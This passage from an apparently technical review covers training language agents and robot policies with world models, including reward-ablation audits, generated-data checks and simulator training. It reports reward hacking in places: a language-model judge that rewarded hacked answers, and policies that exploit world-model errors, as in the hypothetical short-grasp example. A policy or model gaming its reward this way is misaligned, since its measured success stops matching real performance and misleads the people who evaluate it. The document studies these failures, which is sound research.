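One of the tests was ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 13.0% of the tasks before RWML and 32.6% after it, although the training did not reward it for solving tasks. On τ²-bench, where the agent handles customer-service requests, a somewhat larger model improved from 31.9% to 38.8%. When RWML was followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on task success, the agent reached 87.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 81.0% for reinforcement learning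 without RWML.

The agent's success on ALFWorld depended heavily on the training signal. It fell to 2.8% when the researchers trained the agent on the same recordings by likelihood. That version learned to output the next observation without reasoning first, which may have damaged the reasoning it needed to act. Success was 3.6% when a language-model judge that gave partial credit replaced the embedding model, and the paper reports that this judge sometimes rewarded hacked answers. With a judge that gave only 0 or 1, success was 14.5%.

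The researchers also trained a version rewarded only for correct formatting. It solved 15.1% of the ALFWorld tasks, barely more than the untrained model. They took this to confirm that the rest of RWML's gain came from learning how the environment works.

### Wrong targets and coin flips

Che, Yan and colleagues tested that conclusion in their September 2026 audit, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with RWML's reward and with altered rewards, keeping everything else the same. One altered reward compared each prediction with an observation from a different moment in the data, so it rewarded wrong predictions. Another was set by coin flip, regardless of the prediction.

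| Reward | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |
| True observation, rewards shuffled | 52.0% | 28.4% | 71.5% |
| Mismatched observation, rewards shuffled | 49.6% | 31.7% | 75.6% |

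Agents trained on mismatched observations became much worse at predicting but kept 89% of the improvement in single-attempt performance. Agents trained on coin flips kept 73%.

For the last two rows, a program computed the rewards as usual and then shuffled them among the eight predictions for the same input. Like the coin flips, these rewards carry no information about which prediction was better. All three kinds of uninformative reward brought single-attempt success to about 30%. By this measure, around 19 of the 26 points the agent gained do not depend on the content of its predictions. Mismatched observations add about four points, which leaves about three that depend on predicting correctly.

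The small differences are uncertain because Che and colleagues appear to have trained each version only once. The main pattern is much larger than these differences.

The trained agents seem to have become better at choosing actions. They more often considered an action and then decided against it, and they got stuck less often. The untrained agent spent 24.7% of its steps repeating an earlier cycle of observations and actions, while every version trained with GRPO spent less than 5%.

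It isn't clear why rewarding agents by coin flip should teach them this. On average, a random reward favours no output over any other, so its updates should cancel out. But the training objective also included a small bonus that consistently pushed the agents towards less predictable output, which may have widened their search. The audit doesn't test this explanation.

The format-only experiment in the RWML paper seems to contradict the audit, since its reward also carried no information about the environment but brought almost no improvement. The format-only reward probably changed the model much less than the audit's coin-flip reward did, which may explain the difference. Once every answer in a group has the correct format, all of them earn the same reward and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Eight coin flips all agree less than 1% of the time, so almost every group in the audit produced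 a full-sized update.

In the results above, the agent chose from a list of permitted actions. When Che and colleagues withheld the list, true observations were the worst of the three main rewards. Agents trained with them solved 9.0% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for coin flips. A second text game, ScienceWorld, was too hard for the results to show much, as no version solved more than 2% of its tasks in a single attempt.

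#### Where the audit applies

The audit undermines the claim that an agent acts better because it predicts better, at least when the same network does both. Any training can change how that network reasons and acts, so a rise in task success doesn't show that better prediction caused it.

When the world model is separate from the agent, as in the web agent and drawer tests, only its output reaches the agent, so training it can't improve the agent's own habits. If that output describes the wrong consequences, the planner chooses based on false information. A simulator trained on mismatched observations would therefore be useless, even though an agent trained on them did well.

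The audit suggests a useful control for separate world models, which is to train them on random rewards. Coin-flip rewards raised even prediction accuracy, from 45.8% to 52.8%, so part of a world model's improvement could also come from training itself, whatever the reward. RLVR-World's robot video results are some evidence against this, because the model generally improved most on whichever metric served as its reward. Wu and colleagues didn't train a video or web-page model on random rewards to see how much of the improvement would remain.

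### Training robots on generated data

Robot policies can also learn from generated videos used as demonstrations. In Wang and colleagues' VeriTouch experiments, generated video and touch readings improved four policies far more when a program had checked them first.

Unchecked data could make a policy much worse. One of the policies, π0.5, scored 21.7% at wiping a whiteboard when trained on real demonstrations alone, 1.7% when unchecked demonstrations were added, and 30.0% when checked ones were added instead.

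For another policy, which uses touch as well as sight, Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately:

| Training data | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 31.3% |
| With unchecked generated data | 33.3% |
| With data that passed the visual checks | 43.3% |
| With data that passed the visual and touch checks | 51.7% |
| Same as above, but with the generated touch readings replaced by "no contact" | 26.0% |

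Each figure comes from 150 attempts, so the gap between the visual checks and the full set could partly be due to chance. The last row is the most informative because it shows a fault that a score based on the video alone would have missed. The videos and actions had passed every check, but the touch readings were false, and the policy did worse than it did with no generated data.

More checked data helped further. In separate runs with different training settings, the same policy reached 67.0% with four generated demonstrations for every real one and 33.0% with real demonstrations alone.

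### Training a simulator on outcomes

VeriTouch's checks only select from what its world model generates, so they don't show whether training the model itself on a reward would make it more useful. *Physical Canvas* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a two-armed robot with four tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and placing a test tube.

Their world model generates camera images and touch readings from motor commands. To train it further, they used a network that classifies whether an image shows a completed task. They ran the network on both the generated frame and the recorded one, and penalized the world model when the results differed. The generated video therefore has to show a failure when the recording does, which removes the bias towards success that affects judges such as the one in RoboAlign-R1. The network is differentiable, so the researchers used its gradients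 directly instead of a policy gradient.

They then tested three kinds of policy in the world model and on the real robot. The table compares the model before and after training on outcomes.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between simulated and real success rates | 0.602 | 0.885 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 20.98 | 20.70 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.132 |

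The model predicted real success much better, even though its LPIPS got worse by about a third. A developer who chose between the two versions by LPIPS would have kept the worse simulator. The correlations are averages over the four tasks, with nine batches of 20 attempts for each task, so the exact values are uncertain. The improvement was large for the test tubes and for moving blocks, but minimal for the Rubik's Cube task, where the earlier version was already close to the maximum.

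Xing and colleagues also used their world model to train policies by reinforcement learning, with the completion network scoring each simulated attempt. They compared a world model that had no reward training with one trained on rewards for outcomes, for a stable scene, and for agreement between touch and sight.

| Average real success rate | π0.5 | A smaller policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.1% | 11.2% |
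| Trained in the world model without reward training | 67.5% | 16.6% |
| Trained in the world model with reward training | 70.8% | 19.1% |

Practising in either kind of world model produced most of the gain. The better world model added a further 3.3 points for π0.5 and 2.5 for the smaller policy. Results for single tasks often varied by four points or more between repeated runs, so these extra gains may be due to chance. The smaller policy never succeeded at two of the tasks, before or after training, probably because GRPO had no successful attempts to reinforce.

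### Policies that exploit the simulator

Training inside a world model reinforces whatever earns reward there, including actions that succeed only because the model is wrong. The grasping fault in RLVR-World shows how this could happen. Suppose a careful grasp lifts a can 60% of the time, both in the model and in reality, while closing the gripper two centimetres short of the can never lifts it in reality but does 80% of the time in the model. Training would then move the policy towards the short grasp, raising its success rate from 60% to 80% in the model but reducing it to zero on the real robot.

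Testing a finished policy carries less of this risk because the policy doesn't adapt to the model's errors. During training, every update changes which situations the policy reaches. Wu, Luo and colleagues point out that the model's errors then build up along the paths the policy selects.

Several groups describe this as a central problem. According to *WoVR* (2026), false successes in generated videos reward a policy for exploiting the model's systematic errors during reinforcement learning. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds that such errors can misdirect training and make it unstable. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a robot handles objects, even small errors can quickly grow into hallucinations, which also make policy rankings inconsistent.

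The real-robot gains in *Physical Canvas* show that exploitation doesn't always cancel the benefit. But those gains are averages. At unscrewing bottle caps, π0.5 scored 86.6% after training in the improved world model, down from 88.3% before any reinforcement learning. A drop that small could easily be chance, but it could also hide some exploitation. Only comparing simulated and real success during training would reveal that.

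#### Comparing two videos from the same model

Changing what the policy's reward measures can reduce the incentive. *VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot policy inside a small token-predicting world model. The model generates one video from the policy's actions and another from an expert's recorded actions. The reward is higher when the two videos are more similar, measured by pixel difference and LPIPS.

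If the world model always blurs the gripper, the blur appears in both generated videos and largely cancels out. An imaginary success also can't earn more reward than copying the expert's actions, because no video can match the expert's better than one generated from the same actions. After 400 training steps, success on LIBERO, a simulated set of robot tasks, rose from 86.6% to 91.1%. Comparing the generated video with the real recording helped less, and rewarding actions for being close to the expert's, without the world model, added only 1.1 points.

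The drawback, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the policy can't learn to do better than the expert. They call their signal a "verified reward", but it trains the policy and leaves the world model fixed, so their experiment doesn't show whether a world model with better scores would train better policies.

#### Teaching the model about failure

Another remedy is to correct the world model in the situations the policy reaches. Wu, Luo and colleagues do this in their system, World-VLA-Loop, by adding the updated policy's rollouts to the world model's training data. They found that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits.

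Yin and colleagues instead collected varied data before training the policy. A vision-language model proposed tasks based on the scene, and a robot attempted them for up to eight hours without supervision. The wording of the tasks was deliberately varied, which made the robot behave less predictably and fail in more ways. They then trained one world model on six hours of this robot play and another on six hours of human demonstrations.

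| LPIPS on recordings of | Trained on demonstrations | Trained on robot play |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Missed grasps | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| Objects slipping | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| Collisions | 0.086 | 0.074 |

The two models were almost equally good at showing success, but the one trained on play data was 13% to 18% better on these kinds of failure. Training policies inside a world model built on play data raised their real success rates by up to 65%.

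Reinforcement learning with a reward such as LPIPS still needs this kind of data. The reward compares each prediction with a recording, so if every recorded grasp succeeds, a model that shows every grasp succeeding never loses reward for it.
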